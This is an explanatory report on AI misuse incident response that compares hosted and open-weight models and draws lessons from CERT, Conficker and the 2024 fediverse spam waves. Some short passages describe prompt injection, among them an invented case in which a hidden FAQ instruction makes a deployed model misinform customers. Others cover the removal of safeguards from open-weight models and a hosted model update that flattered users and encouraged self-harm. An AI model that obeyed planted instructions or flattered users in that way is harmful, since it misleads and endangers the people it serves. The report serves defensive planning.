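# Responding to AI misuse incidents in decentralized and centralized ecosystems

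## What incident response requires and how control differs between ecosystems

Artificial intelligence (AI) incident response means detecting, analysing, containing and repairing events in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does, and learning from them. It grew out of cybersecurity, where computer emergency response teams (CERTs) receive reports of flaws and break-ins and coordinate the parties who must act. AI adds a difficulty because control over a model may be held by one company or spread among many people. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it or switch it off for every user, but when thousands of people run their own copies, each person can switch off only their own.

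*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes attacks on AI systems from "AI-induced incidents." In an attack, someone targets the system, for example by stealing a model, planting bad material in its training data, or hiding instructions in text the model will read (prompt injection). In an AI-induced incident, the harm comes from misuse of the system, such as a criminal using a model to help build a weapon, or from malfunction, such as a chatbot inventing facts or encouraging a user's delusions. Some events are both attack and misuse, such as when an intruder hijacks a company's AI assistant and uses it to send fraudulent mail. Laws define incidents in their own ways.

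Responders need to distinguish misuse from attacks and malfunctions because the owner of an attacked or malfunctioning system normally wants it repaired, while a misused system may be doing exactly what the person running it wants.

### The stages of a response

NIST's older guidance described four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced that cycle with functions that run continuously, partly because recovery that once took a day or two now often takes weeks or months. The old phases are still the easiest way to see what has to happen and in what order. Suppose a fraudster opens a dozen accounts with a chatbot company and uses them to write messages posing as a bank.

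To prepare for incidents, a company decides which records to keep, which signs of abuse should raise an alarm, and who may suspend accounts or take a model offline when the chief executive is unavailable. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) advises companies to preserve raw outputs as well as prompts. Without the outputs, an investigator cannot reconstruct what happened.

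The company may detect the misuse through its own monitoring software, which flags hundreds of near-identical requests, or through complaints from the bank's customers. In the analysis that follows, staff confirm that the messages are fraudulent, link the dozen accounts to one person, estimate how many people received the messages and work out why the company's filters didn't block the requests.

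Containment limits the damage before anyone has a full remedy. The company copies its evidence, suspends the accounts and blocks that pattern of request. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts a provider's options into restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, removal of features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. The paper separates containment from repair, and the fraud case shows why. Suspending an account does nothing about the messages already in thousands of inboxes, which only the email services, the bank and the recipients can deal with. Repair means changing the filter or the model so that a new account cannot do the same thing, then testing that the change works and has broken nothing else.

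In the review, staff need a dated record to work out when the first usable sign appeared and why nobody acted on it sooner. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), recommends an auditable timeline from detection to recovery, along with regular rehearsals so that staff can contain incidents faster.

All of this assumes that a company controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote only for models whose access is controlled by the developer or another upstream party, and warned that their restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. Practitioners still want plans that fit other arrangements. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society ranked response playbooks fitted to AI supply chains and deployment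 models third among security priorities for cost-effectiveness.

### Who can see, decide and act

Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's website, app or application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", though Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most releases leave out the training data and pipeline.

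Deployment is centralized when one provider runs the system and can change or stop it for every user. It is decentralized when many independent parties run their own copies and none can change or stop the others'. To tell which applies, it helps to ask, for each layer of the system, who can see misuse, who has the authority to decide on a response, and who can carry it out. These may be different people even within one company. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample plan, for example, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and an engineer does the work. In a decentralized ecosystem, they may be different organizations in different countries, with no contract between them.

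The table compares a hosted model with an open-weight model that its users run themselves. Distribution here means the channels through which copies of a model or its outputs reach other people. A hub is a site that stores and distributes models, datasets or add-ons made by others.

| Layer | Who can see misuse | Who may decide | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, hosted model | The provider, through its own service | The provider | The provider, for all users |
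| Weights, open-weight model | Nobody, from the weights alone | The developer for new versions; each holder for its own copy | Each holder, on its own copy |
| Hosting, hosted model | The provider, across all accounts | The provider | The provider, for every user at once |
| Hosting, open-weight model | Each operator, on its own server | Each operator | Each operator, on its own server |
| Application, hosted model | The app's maker; the provider sees the app's requests | Both | The maker can suspend a user; the provider can cut off the app |
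| Application, open-weight model | The app's maker | The app's maker | The app's maker |
| Distribution, hosted model | Platforms where users post outputs | Each platform | Each platform, on its own site |
| Distribution, open-weight model | Hubs see downloads but not later use | Each hub | Each hub, for new downloads only |

Hosting gives a central provider its main advantage in detection. Nelson and colleagues observe that a service provider may notice malicious activity before its customers do, because it can compare events across all of them. The fraudster's dozen accounts might each look harmless, but a provider that sees all twelve can spot the shared wording in their requests. If those requests were spread over twelve private servers, no one would see them all.

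Control over a model's weights determines whether its developer can reverse a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. After outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, central control let the company quickly restore the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million monthly downloads from the hub Hugging Face. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that this helps only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

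Hubs have only partial information about the models they host. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), which deals with non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, reports that hosting platforms record download counts and the relationships between models. Many developers also ask for contact details before a download. These records can show who obtained a model, but they don't limit what that person does with it. The records are also incomplete. Hugging Face alone holds more than two million models, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research showing that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked, so a responder who finds a flaw in one model may be unable to list everything built on it. Copies also spread through less regulated channels, including the dark-web forums mentioned in *International AI Safety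 Report 2025* (2025).

Developers of open-weight models can still detect some misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest that they watch for abuse of comparable hosted systems, test altered versions of their models that appear in public, and share early warnings with one another. These methods can reveal that a kind of misuse is occurring, but they will rarely identify the person responsible, and the developer has no account to suspend.

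### Ecosystems that mix the two

Few real ecosystems fit entirely in one column of that comparison. A business can choose an open-weight model and pay another company, an inference provider, to run it. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* predicts that businesses will adopt open-weight models faster than they start running them on their own machines. Fireworks, an inference provider, says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. An inference provider has much the same powers over its own customers as the maker of a hosted model. It can monitor traffic, suspend an account or stop serving a model.

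A company that hosts an open-weight model cannot stop a suspended customer from using the same model through another provider. Switching may take little effort. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, covers more than 300 models from over 60 providers, according to the investment firm a16z. An open-weight model can therefore have several central points of control at once, each with authority only over its own customers.

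At the other extreme are machines that nobody supervises as a group. For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS worked with the firm Censys to scan the internet for computers running Ollama, a program that lets people run open-weight models themselves. They found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days, TechInformed reported. Nearly half had settings that let the model operate other software, according to The Hacker News (2026). Ollama accepts connections only from the same machine by default, so the hosts were exposed by their operators' choices rather than by a newly discovered flaw. A responder therefore can't fix the problem with a patch and has to persuade thousands of strangers to secure their machines. Scans miss machines that accept no outside connections, and so do commercial usage figures. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, points out that OpenRouter's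 data leave out such machines because they cover only models available through its managed service.

Even when a model is hosted centrally, its output is decentralized. The fraudster's messages left the chatbot company's servers within seconds. An image may pass through several social networks whose operators have no link to the model's maker, and the people who share it rarely disclose how they made it. Some developers put a watermark, a faint or invisible signal, into each image so that others can trace it to the model. Making these signals survive deliberate evasion is still an open problem, as *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* acknowledges.

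### Measuring speed and what remains

Responses across such different arrangements can be compared using four measures. Time to detect runs from the start of an incident until a party able to respond recognises it. Time to contain runs from detection until further harm stops or falls sharply. Coverage is the share of affected systems that a fix or block has reached at a given time. Residual exposure is the harm that remains possible because some systems never receive the fix.

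The measures fit together in a simple formula. Total harm up to day T is the harm rate h(t), in cases per day, summed over time:

H(T) = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt

If every affected system contributes equally to the harm, the rate of harm at time t is h(t) = h₀ × (1 − c(t)), where h₀ is the rate before anyone responds and c(t) is coverage, the fraction of affected systems that have the fix. Late detection keeps the rate at h₀ for longer, slow adoption of the fix makes the rate fall more slowly, and incomplete adoption keeps it from reaching zero.

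Here is an example with invented numbers. AI-written scam messages catch 100 people a day on each of two messaging services. One company runs the first service. It notices after 8 days and blocks the messages everywhere at once, so the total stops at 800 cases. The other service is a federated network, a set of independently run servers that exchange messages through a shared protocol. Its administrators notice after 1 day, with 100 cases behind them, but each server has to install the block for itself. The rate falls towards a floor of 5 cases a day, from servers that never install it, and the excess above the floor halves every 12 hours. With t in days, from day 1 onwards:

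h(t) = 5 + 95 × 2^(−2(t − 1))

The rate falls to about 29 cases a day one day after detection and about 11 after two days. The excess above the floor adds up to roughly 69 cases (95 × 0.5 ÷ ln 2). By day 30 the network has had 100 + 69 + (29 × 5) cases, or about 314, well under half the company's total. But cases continue at the floor rate of 5 a day, and the network's total passes 800 at about day 127.

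Which service did better therefore depends on the detection delay, the unpatched remainder and the period counted, and modest changes in these reverse the order. If the company had noticed after 3 days, it would have stopped at 300 cases, slightly fewer than the network had by day 30. If the network's cases had levelled off at 20 a day instead of 5, it would have passed 800 at about day 33, and at 1 a day, only at about day 630.

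The example overstates how well both services would reduce harm. Suspended users open new accounts, so a central block seldom brings the rate to zero. For the decentralized ecosystem, the example assumes that all operators contribute equally to the harm, but those who install a fix promptly may be the careful ones whose systems were doing little harm. Coverage of 95 per cent could then remove much less than 95 per cent of the cases. Real harm rates are also hard to obtain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-related harms as limited for most risks, so comparisons usually have to rely on dates and partial counts.

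### Capacity and willingness

An incident can take a long time to contain because nobody has the power to stop the harm, or because somebody who has that power hesitates. O'Brien and colleagues list reasons a provider might hesitate: legal exposure, lost revenue, reputational damage, and the fear that a less careful competitor will take its customers. They also worry that companies will be slower to withdraw a model once hospitals, banks or software firms have built on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, but few other products relied on either at the time.

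In decentralized ecosystems the mismatch is often reversed. The developer of an open-weight model may badly want to withdraw a dangerous version but be unable to, while some of the people who could withdraw it prefer to keep it. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Those users wanted a model without safeguards, so they are very unlikely to install an update that restores them.

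## Computer emergency response teams and their extension to AI

Computer security has long faced the problem of getting updates to people who can't or won't install them. The usual answer has been a coordinating body that everyone trusts but that cannot give orders. The first such body was set up after a worm outbreak in 1988.

### The Morris worm and the first coordination centre

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released an internet worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It got into Unix computers through flaws in common network programs and by guessing weak passwords. Morris had designed it to reinfect some machines that already held a copy, and the copies piled up until the computers could do little besides run them. The usual estimate is 6,000 infected machines, a tenth of the internet, though that figure was little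 better than a guess.

Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere worked out how to stop the worm within about a day, but they had more trouble telling everyone else. Nobody had a full list of whom to call, and many administrators had disconnected their machines from the network and so could not receive the emails explaining the remedy. Within weeks the US defence research agency DARPA, which had paid for much of the early internet, set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It was the world's first computer security incident response team, according to the university's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*.

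CERT/CC took reports from anyone, kept them confidential, worked out who else was affected and helped those parties agree on a fix. It could not order a company to repair a product or a university to install the fix. This lack of authority was useful because companies will more readily admit an embarrassing flaw to a body that neither regulates nor competes with them.

### Coordinated disclosure

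Coordinated disclosure is the procedure that developed around such centres. Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made image file can take over any computer that opens it in a popular photo viewer. She reports this privately to the viewer's maker, or to CERT/CC if the maker doesn't answer. The maker's engineers validate the report by reproducing the takeover and finding out which versions of the viewer are vulnerable.

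The researcher and the maker then observe an embargo, publishing nothing about the flaw so that attackers don't learn of it before a fix exists. By default, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after it first tries to reach the maker, whether or not there is a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. A deadline gives slow makers a reason to hurry. Once the fix is ready, the maker releases it with an advisory that lists the affected versions and what users should do. The full technical details come out at the same time or some weeks later.

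Releasing the fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to locate the flaw. Users who delay installing the fix are then in more danger than they were during the embargo.

Coordinating disclosure is harder when the same faulty code is in many companies' products. The coordinator has to find every affected vendor, and each one it tells could leak the flaw. If one vendor patches early, it exposes the rest, so vendors tend to wait for the slowest. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. The flaw affected most makers of DNS software, and they released their patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky planned to withhold the details for another month while network operators installed the patches, but the details leaked after 13 days.

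### Conficker

Four months later, on 21 November 2008, a worm called Conficker began to spread through Windows computers. Microsoft had issued a patch on 23 October for the flaw the worm used. By January 2009 some 30 per cent of Windows machines still lacked the patch, according to an estimate in the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned.

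The Conficker worm joined the machines it infected into a botnet, a network of computers that one person controls remotely. Each day, all the infected machines generated the same new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of those names to reach the whole botnet. But researchers soon worked out how the worm generated the list, so they could calculate the names in advance and register them first.

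The security firm FireEye had tried registering a botnet's domain names before its operators could, against the earlier botnet Srizbi, but stopped after about two weeks because of the cost. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) recounts that a small firm called Support Intelligence was registering 500 of Conficker's names a day at its own expense when it asked for help in January 2009. Piscitello worked for ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system. In early February, ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI, several researchers and the companies that run .com, .org, .info and .biz met in Atlanta and agreed to block the names together. ICANN waived its registration fees. China's registry, antivirus companies and Georgia Tech, which stored the data, also joined. When the Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February, it had registered every name on the worm's list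 for the next ten days.

Researchers noticed the worm within a day of its release, but organizing a block took 83 days. The worm's author quickly responded with a new version, Conficker C, which would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April. The names would be spread over more than 100 top-level domains (the endings of names, such as .com or .in), most of them run by separate national registries. Each infected machine would try 500 of the 50,000 names.

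Blocking nearly all of these names would not have been enough. Suppose each machine chose its 500 names at random, and the author registered 100 names through registries that had declined to help. Those 100 would be only 0.2 per cent of the day's list, but each machine would have about a 37 per cent chance (0.998⁵⁰⁰) of missing all of them, so about 63 per cent of the machines would receive new instructions in a single day.

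ICANN's staff had never handled an emergency of this kind, and they had about a month to persuade more than 100 registries to block the domain names. Their contact details were sometimes wrong or led to people without authority to act. Some registries would not block names without a court order, and Piscitello points out that when the list changes daily, even one day in court can spoil the response. Most registries cooperated, however, and nothing happened on 1 April, when the group blocked every name.

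By then, though, the group had lost part of the botnet. In March its volunteers had failed to register two or three domain names, and nearly a million computers upgraded to Conficker C, which could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another. About a week after 1 April, Conficker's author used that route to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the fake product at $50 to $100 each, though probably not all of them through Conficker.

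The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members, who regarded keeping the author from controlling the botnet as their biggest success and failing to clean the infected computers as their biggest failure. The success is hard to test because members were assessing their own work, nobody had identified the author, and the author, according to the review, "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest." Some members suspected that media attention had scared the author off. Still, the botnet's only known large-scale use relied on the machines that had escaped the block, which suggests that the block mattered.

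The evidence for the failure is much better. A year after the worm's release, between five and thirteen million computers were still infected with the early versions. Asghari and colleagues tracked infections in 62 countries until 2014, using records of machines that contacted the blocked domains, and found nearly a million remaining after six years. Germany, Japan and several other countries had set up national centres to warn infected users through their internet providers. These centres had no visible effect on the speed of clean-up, which seemed even slower than the rate at which people replaced Windows XP computers. Some providers may have decided that a botnet that nobody controlled wasn't worth cleaning up, so the centres might do better against an active threat.

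Members also disagreed about how the group should have been run. Its mailing list had about 300 people by late March, too many for quick decisions, but the group needed the national registries that made it so large. One member recalled that they "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do." Several thought that two or three paid staff might have prevented the March mistakes. Piscitello warned against replacing volunteers entirely with formal structures, because some people could then no longer take part. But he doubted that goodwill could sustain a response to several such incidents at once.

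### AI response teams and playbooks

Carnegie Mellon extended the CERT model to AI in August 2023, when it launched the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). People report attacks on AI systems, or flaws in them, through the same web form that CERT/CC uses for ordinary software. The team concentrates on systems that matter to defence and national security.

Two of its leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, described the first months at a security conference in 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, they had found that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities" and that existing procedures were mature enough to build on. McIlvenny expected at least a fifth of the team's structure to change. The complexity of AI systems made it harder to decide which reports were urgent and to trace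 faults to their causes, and good tools for finding flaws did not yet exist. These lessons came from work on flaws in AI systems, such as memory leaks in the chips that run them, so they are limited evidence of how well a response team would handle misuse.

The US government's first efforts had a similar focus. In 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two tabletop exercises, in which officials and companies talked through an imaginary AI security incident. CISA used the second to test a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. It published the finished playbook in January 2025 as a guide to voluntary information sharing. The playbook defines an incident as something that endangers the confidentiality, integrity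 or availability of an AI system, of related systems or of their data. This definition does not cover a fraudster who pays for a chatbot account and asks the chatbot for scam messages.

Planning for AI incident response began to include misuse with the AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025. In the plan, the White House told NIST to work with industry to include AI in the standards, practices and equipment of incident response teams, including the portable kits they carry to an affected site. By May 2026, two workstreams were planned, according to Raunak and Cihon. One would update cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI, and the other would make recommendations for misuse and malfunction, especially where they threaten national security or public safety.

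Industry guidance has the same imbalance. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework lists deepfakes and AI-assisted phishing among its incident types, but its six sample playbooks all deal with attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data or false memories planted in an agent. The framework offers workable remedies for those attacks, including reverting to an earlier version of the model, retraining from trusted data and replacing stolen access keys.

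The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) treats patches and fixed procedures as insufficient for systems whose behaviour changes while they run. It proposes that organizations rate each system on observability (how well they can follow what it is doing and why) and controllability (whether they can halt or change it). A company that can control a system but not observe it may have to shut all of it down because it can't find the faulty part.

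One of the guide's invented scenarios shows how responsibility can become unclear when several companies contribute to a system. One firm builds a language model, another adapts it for call centres, and a third deploys it with its own FAQ page. Someone hides an instruction in that page, and the system starts telling customers that all returns are free. The two suppliers find nothing wrong on their side, nobody has a record of the change, and the third firm suspends the service without learning the cause. The guide recommends shared records of each system's components and data so that the firms could trace the fault together. It presents this as a concept for organizations to develop, not as a working national service.

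### Information-sharing centres

The Action Plan also called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). Companies in banking, health care and other industries already use ISACs to exchange warnings. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. In February 2026 the CISA official Nick Andersen called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A body already using the name AI-ISAC announced its launch in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), apparently separately from the government's plan. The information technology industry's ISAC would prefer to use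 existing centres rather than create a new one, as it argued in IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*.

The government moved faster on software flaws, which AI tools were finding in unprecedented numbers by 2026. In July it opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of flaws and helps decide which to patch first. The Software Engineering Institute helped develop its reporting platform, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Gold Eagle follows the CERT model closely because it coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) explains.

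Accounts at the launch of Gold Eagle differed on who was in charge. CyberScoop named the Treasury as manager, while SC Media wrote that the administration had not specified who would run daily operations. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reported that CISA and the Treasury added a tool in August that spots duplicate reports and helps to validate them. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much but saw value in help with setting priorities. Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds in software, so someone who wanted to report a fraud ring's use of a chatbot would need to go elsewhere.

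### Misuse without a patch or an owner

Misuse is harder to fit into this system than the shared vocabulary suggests. Coordinated disclosure depends on someone reproducing the problem. The photo viewer fails every time it opens the bad image, but a chatbot might give dangerous instructions in only one of every 200 replies to the same prompt. The chance of seeing no failure in n attempts is then 0.995ⁿ, so a tester needs about 600 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Checking a repair takes as much work, since 600 harmless replies in a row show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 200.

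Misuse may also involve no flaw to repair. A model's ability to write a convincing message from a bank is useful to banks as well as to fraudsters, so a developer can't remove it the way it would fix a programming error. A provider of a hosted model can at least refuse suspicious requests. But a researcher who finds a way round an open-weight model's safeguards must either keep it under embargo indefinitely or publish it knowing that it will still work on old copies. The developer can neither observe nor control copies on private machines, a combination the Japanese guide calls "unmanaged" and considers the most dangerous.

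But Conficker exploited a flaw in software that had both an owner and a patch, and millions of computers stayed infected anyway. The working group got its results by sharing indicators (the lists of names that infected machines would contact), finding the right people at more than 100 registries, and imposing the same block everywhere. AI companies could do much the same even if they could not repair a model. If one provider links a set of payment cards, email addresses and repeated prompts to a fraud ring, others can search their own accounts for them. Raunak and Cihon give the example of a state that runs cyber operations through several accounts with an AI provider. Once banned, its operators could move to a competitor that did not know about them.

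Existing channels may be good enough for sharing much of the information about AI misuse. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told CyberScoop that AI-written phishing might turn out to be no different from other phishing, or might need new ways of sharing information. Companies' lawyers could be a bigger obstacle than the channels. The US government's new council for critical infrastructure lacks the liability protections that let companies discuss incidents openly under its predecessor, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The Conficker group dealt with a milder version of this distrust by keeping its data at a university and letting companies restrict how others used the data they contributed.

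The group also had an advantage that responders to AI misuse often lack. Conficker's early versions had to contact a domain to get new instructions, so the group could cut them off there. An open-weight model on a private computer can run without contacting an outside server, so shared blocks can limit where its output spreads but cannot stop it from producing more.

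## The fediverse spam waves of 2024

The fediverse is a federated network of social media servers that exchange posts through a protocol called ActivityPub. Blocking is routine there, whereas the Conficker group had to build its shared block in an emergency. Spammers flooded the fediverse twice in 2024. The first wave lasted almost a week, but volunteers stopped most of the second within two days. The spammers used simple scripts rather than AI. As with open-weight models, stopping the misuse was difficult because there were thousands of separate operators and none could give orders to the others.

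### How posts travel and what an administrator can do

Fediverse users have an account on one server and can follow people on any other. Suppose Ana, on server A, follows Ben, on server B. *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (2019) explains that her follow creates a subscription between the two servers. Server B then sends server A a copy of each new post by Ben. Even if Ana didn't follow Ben, he could reach her by mentioning her in a post. Spammers use mentions because each one sends a stranger a notification.

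Each server's administrator decides who may join. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) lists the options as open registration, registration by application, or no registration. Administrators can also delete posts and suspend accounts on their own servers, but they have less power over spam from other servers. They can block the spam accounts one at a time or act against the whole server that hosts them.

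Mastodon, the most widely used fediverse software, lets administrators limit or suspend another server. Sunny Garden's *Spam Comes To The Fediverse*, by the administrator of a small server, explains the difference. Limiting a server hides its posts from everyone except people who follow the accounts there, and the administrator can undo it at any time. Suspending a server ends all communication with it and deletes every follow between the two servers' users, and lifting the suspension doesn't restore those follows. Administrators can also import a blocklist, a file naming servers that someone else has judged harmful.

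### May 2023: spam from one large server

On 4 May 2023 spammers began an attack on mastodon.social, a large server that the Mastodon project runs itself. Renaud Chaput, a programmer who worked on the project's servers, described the attack to Krebs on Security (2023). It started with private messages promoting a cryptocurrency scam. The spammers opened accounts from more than 1,500 internet addresses, and at one point registrations jumped from about 3 to 900 a minute. Mastodon's software could not detect this. Chaput briefly closed registration on mastodon.social and a sister server, and soon afterwards someone bombarded both with at least 200,000 requests a second for three hours. The spam died down after the team added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups.

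Because Chaput's team controlled the source of the spam, the team's remedy protected every other server too. Bursts of spam still continued for at least ten days, and the spammers moved to other large servers where the team had no authority. At least two administrators of other servers suspended mastodon.social without realising that this would permanently delete their users' connections to it.

The spam software's author told Krebs they had earned just over $2,000 from about 100,000 messages, or 2 cents each. By then, they had also published the software for anyone to use. Chaput worried that servers with fewer staff would be easy targets.

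### February 2024: spam from neglected servers

Nine months later, spammers found those servers. Fyra Labs' *Cyberbullying Gone Global*, a hurried investigation that acknowledges it may contain mistakes, traces the wave to a feud between two Japanese groups on the chat service Discord. One group, mostly schoolchildren, wanted to make the other look like criminals. A member wrote a script that opened accounts in bulk on servers running Misskey, a fediverse program popular in Japan, and posted spam from them. A later version apparently worked on Mastodon too. The script needed only unmonitored servers with open registration, not a software flaw.

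The group tried the script on small servers in early February, and on the 12th an account on one Misskey server posted bomb threats. The volume rose sharply on Thursday 15 February, and the main campaign began the next day, according to Sunny Garden (2024). In *Spammy Saturday*, the journalist Ernie Smith (2024) recalls receiving a flood of messages on Friday morning that by Saturday had become a standard advertisement for a Discord group.

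Administrators already had urgent security updates to install. *Mastodon security patch released* (2024) announced a fix for several flaws on 14 February, and *Another Mastodon security patch released* (2024) announced a fix for one more on 16 February.

Over the weekend, administrators compiled and shared blocklists. DomainTools' *Nowhere Near Extinction* (2024), whose author ran a Mastodon server, reports that at first administrators could only limit or suspend the offending servers. It praises how well people shared information. But the number of servers sending spam kept growing, and each new name had to reach thousands of administrators. Spammers could also use public lists to see which servers to abandon. Misskey.io, a large Japanese server, began accepting only posts from people its users already followed.

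On Monday 19 February a leader of the troll group announced that Japanese authorities had detained the script's author. Fyra Labs could not confirm this, and the attacks continued, possibly because other people had copies of the script. The wave faded after almost a week. As far as Sunny Garden could tell, the spammers had made peace or grown bored. By then most of the affected servers had closed registration or been blocked by many other servers. The blocks probably reduced the spam, but there is little evidence that they ended it.

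Few people seem to have received any spam, but those who did received a lot. Smith mentions an informal poll in which 6 per cent of roughly a thousand people had experienced the problem. The true share could be well above or below that, because the respondents were people who happened to see the poll and chose to answer, and the poll was taking answers before the wave had ended. Sunny Garden's records show a similar concentration. The server had 517 active users and handled 57 reports that month, probably a record, and a few accounts received all the spam.

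Mastodon's main remedy came too late for this wave. *New Mastodon releases* (2024) announced version 4.2.8 on 23 February. According to Mastodon's release notes, the update closed registration on every server whose administrator had never chosen a setting. If an administrator reopened registration and no moderator was then active for a week, the software would require approval for each new account. Owners who have lost interest in a server don't usually install updates, but Sunny Garden pointed out that many of them rent their servers from specialist hosting companies, which update all their customers at once. The safeguard could therefore reach many abandoned servers without their owners' help.

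### October 2024: contacting the sources

The script reappeared on 8 October 2024. This time the response was coordinated through Independent Federated Trust and Safety (IFTAS), a non-profit that supported volunteer moderators and hosted an online community for them, IFTAS Connect. IFTAS's *Coordinated Community Response Mitigates Fediverse Spam Attack* (2024) reports that its members had a shared spreadsheet of the servers sending spam within an hour of seeing the first messages.

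Fewer than 100 servers were sending the spam, but as many as 30,000 servers and related services might receive it. So the volunteers dropped February's approach of asking all the recipients to block the senders, and wrote to the senders' administrators instead. They drafted an alert in English, translated it into Japanese and Chinese, and looked up contact details. Within the hour, administrators began closing registration and deleting the spam accounts.

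After 24 hours, ten servers were still sending spam. IFTAS advised other administrators to limit them and sent abuse reports to their hosting companies, which dealt with several of the servers. That left six "ghost ships" that nobody was monitoring. IFTAS put them on its Do Not Interact list, and the FediCheck tool automatically blocked them on servers that used it. By IFTAS's account, the community had stopped almost all the spam within 48 hours.

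IFTAS was judging its own work and published no count of messages. It also did not say how many servers were involved in February, so we cannot rule out that October's wave was easier to stop. But it tracked each server's response in a spreadsheet, which makes its account of October firmer evidence than an informal poll.

Of the changes since February, contacting administrators directly probably helped the most. When an administrator closes registration on a server that is sending spam, every potential recipient benefits, including those unaware of the attack, whereas a block protects only the server that applies it. Shared lists were introduced at the end, for six servers, and FediCheck protected only its own users.

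The effect of Mastodon's new defaults is harder to judge. IFTAS thought they had probably helped somewhat. Most of October's spam came from Misskey servers, which may be because Mastodon had closed off its own abandoned servers, or because the script's author had originally written it for Misskey.

### How quickly servers install a fix

The volunteers only had to write to fewer than 100 administrators because they could tell from the spam which servers needed attention. By contrast, a flaw in Mastodon's software affects every server running it, and each one needs the fix.

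On 26 January 2024 a user reported a flaw that let attackers impersonate accounts on other servers, according to We Distribute's *Mastodon Exploit Allows for Remote Impersonation and Takeover* (2024). Mastodon gave administrators a few days' notice, released the fix on 1 February and withheld the technical details until 15 February. It also sent emails and put a prominent warning in the software's control panel. The hosting company Mythic Beasts reported in *Mastodon security update* that it had updated all the Mastodon servers it managed in just over an hour. Almost half of active servers had the fix after 19 hours, according to dansup (2024), who develops the fediverse server tracker FediDB. The share was just over 66 per cent after five days, according to Help Net Security's *Lagging Mastodon admins urged to patch critical account takeover flaw (CVE-2024-23832)* (2024).

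The number of vulnerable servers at first halved every 19 hours, but about a third were still vulnerable after five days. At the initial rate, only about 1 per cent would have been. Attentive administrators and hosting companies acted on the first day, and the rest were slow or absent.

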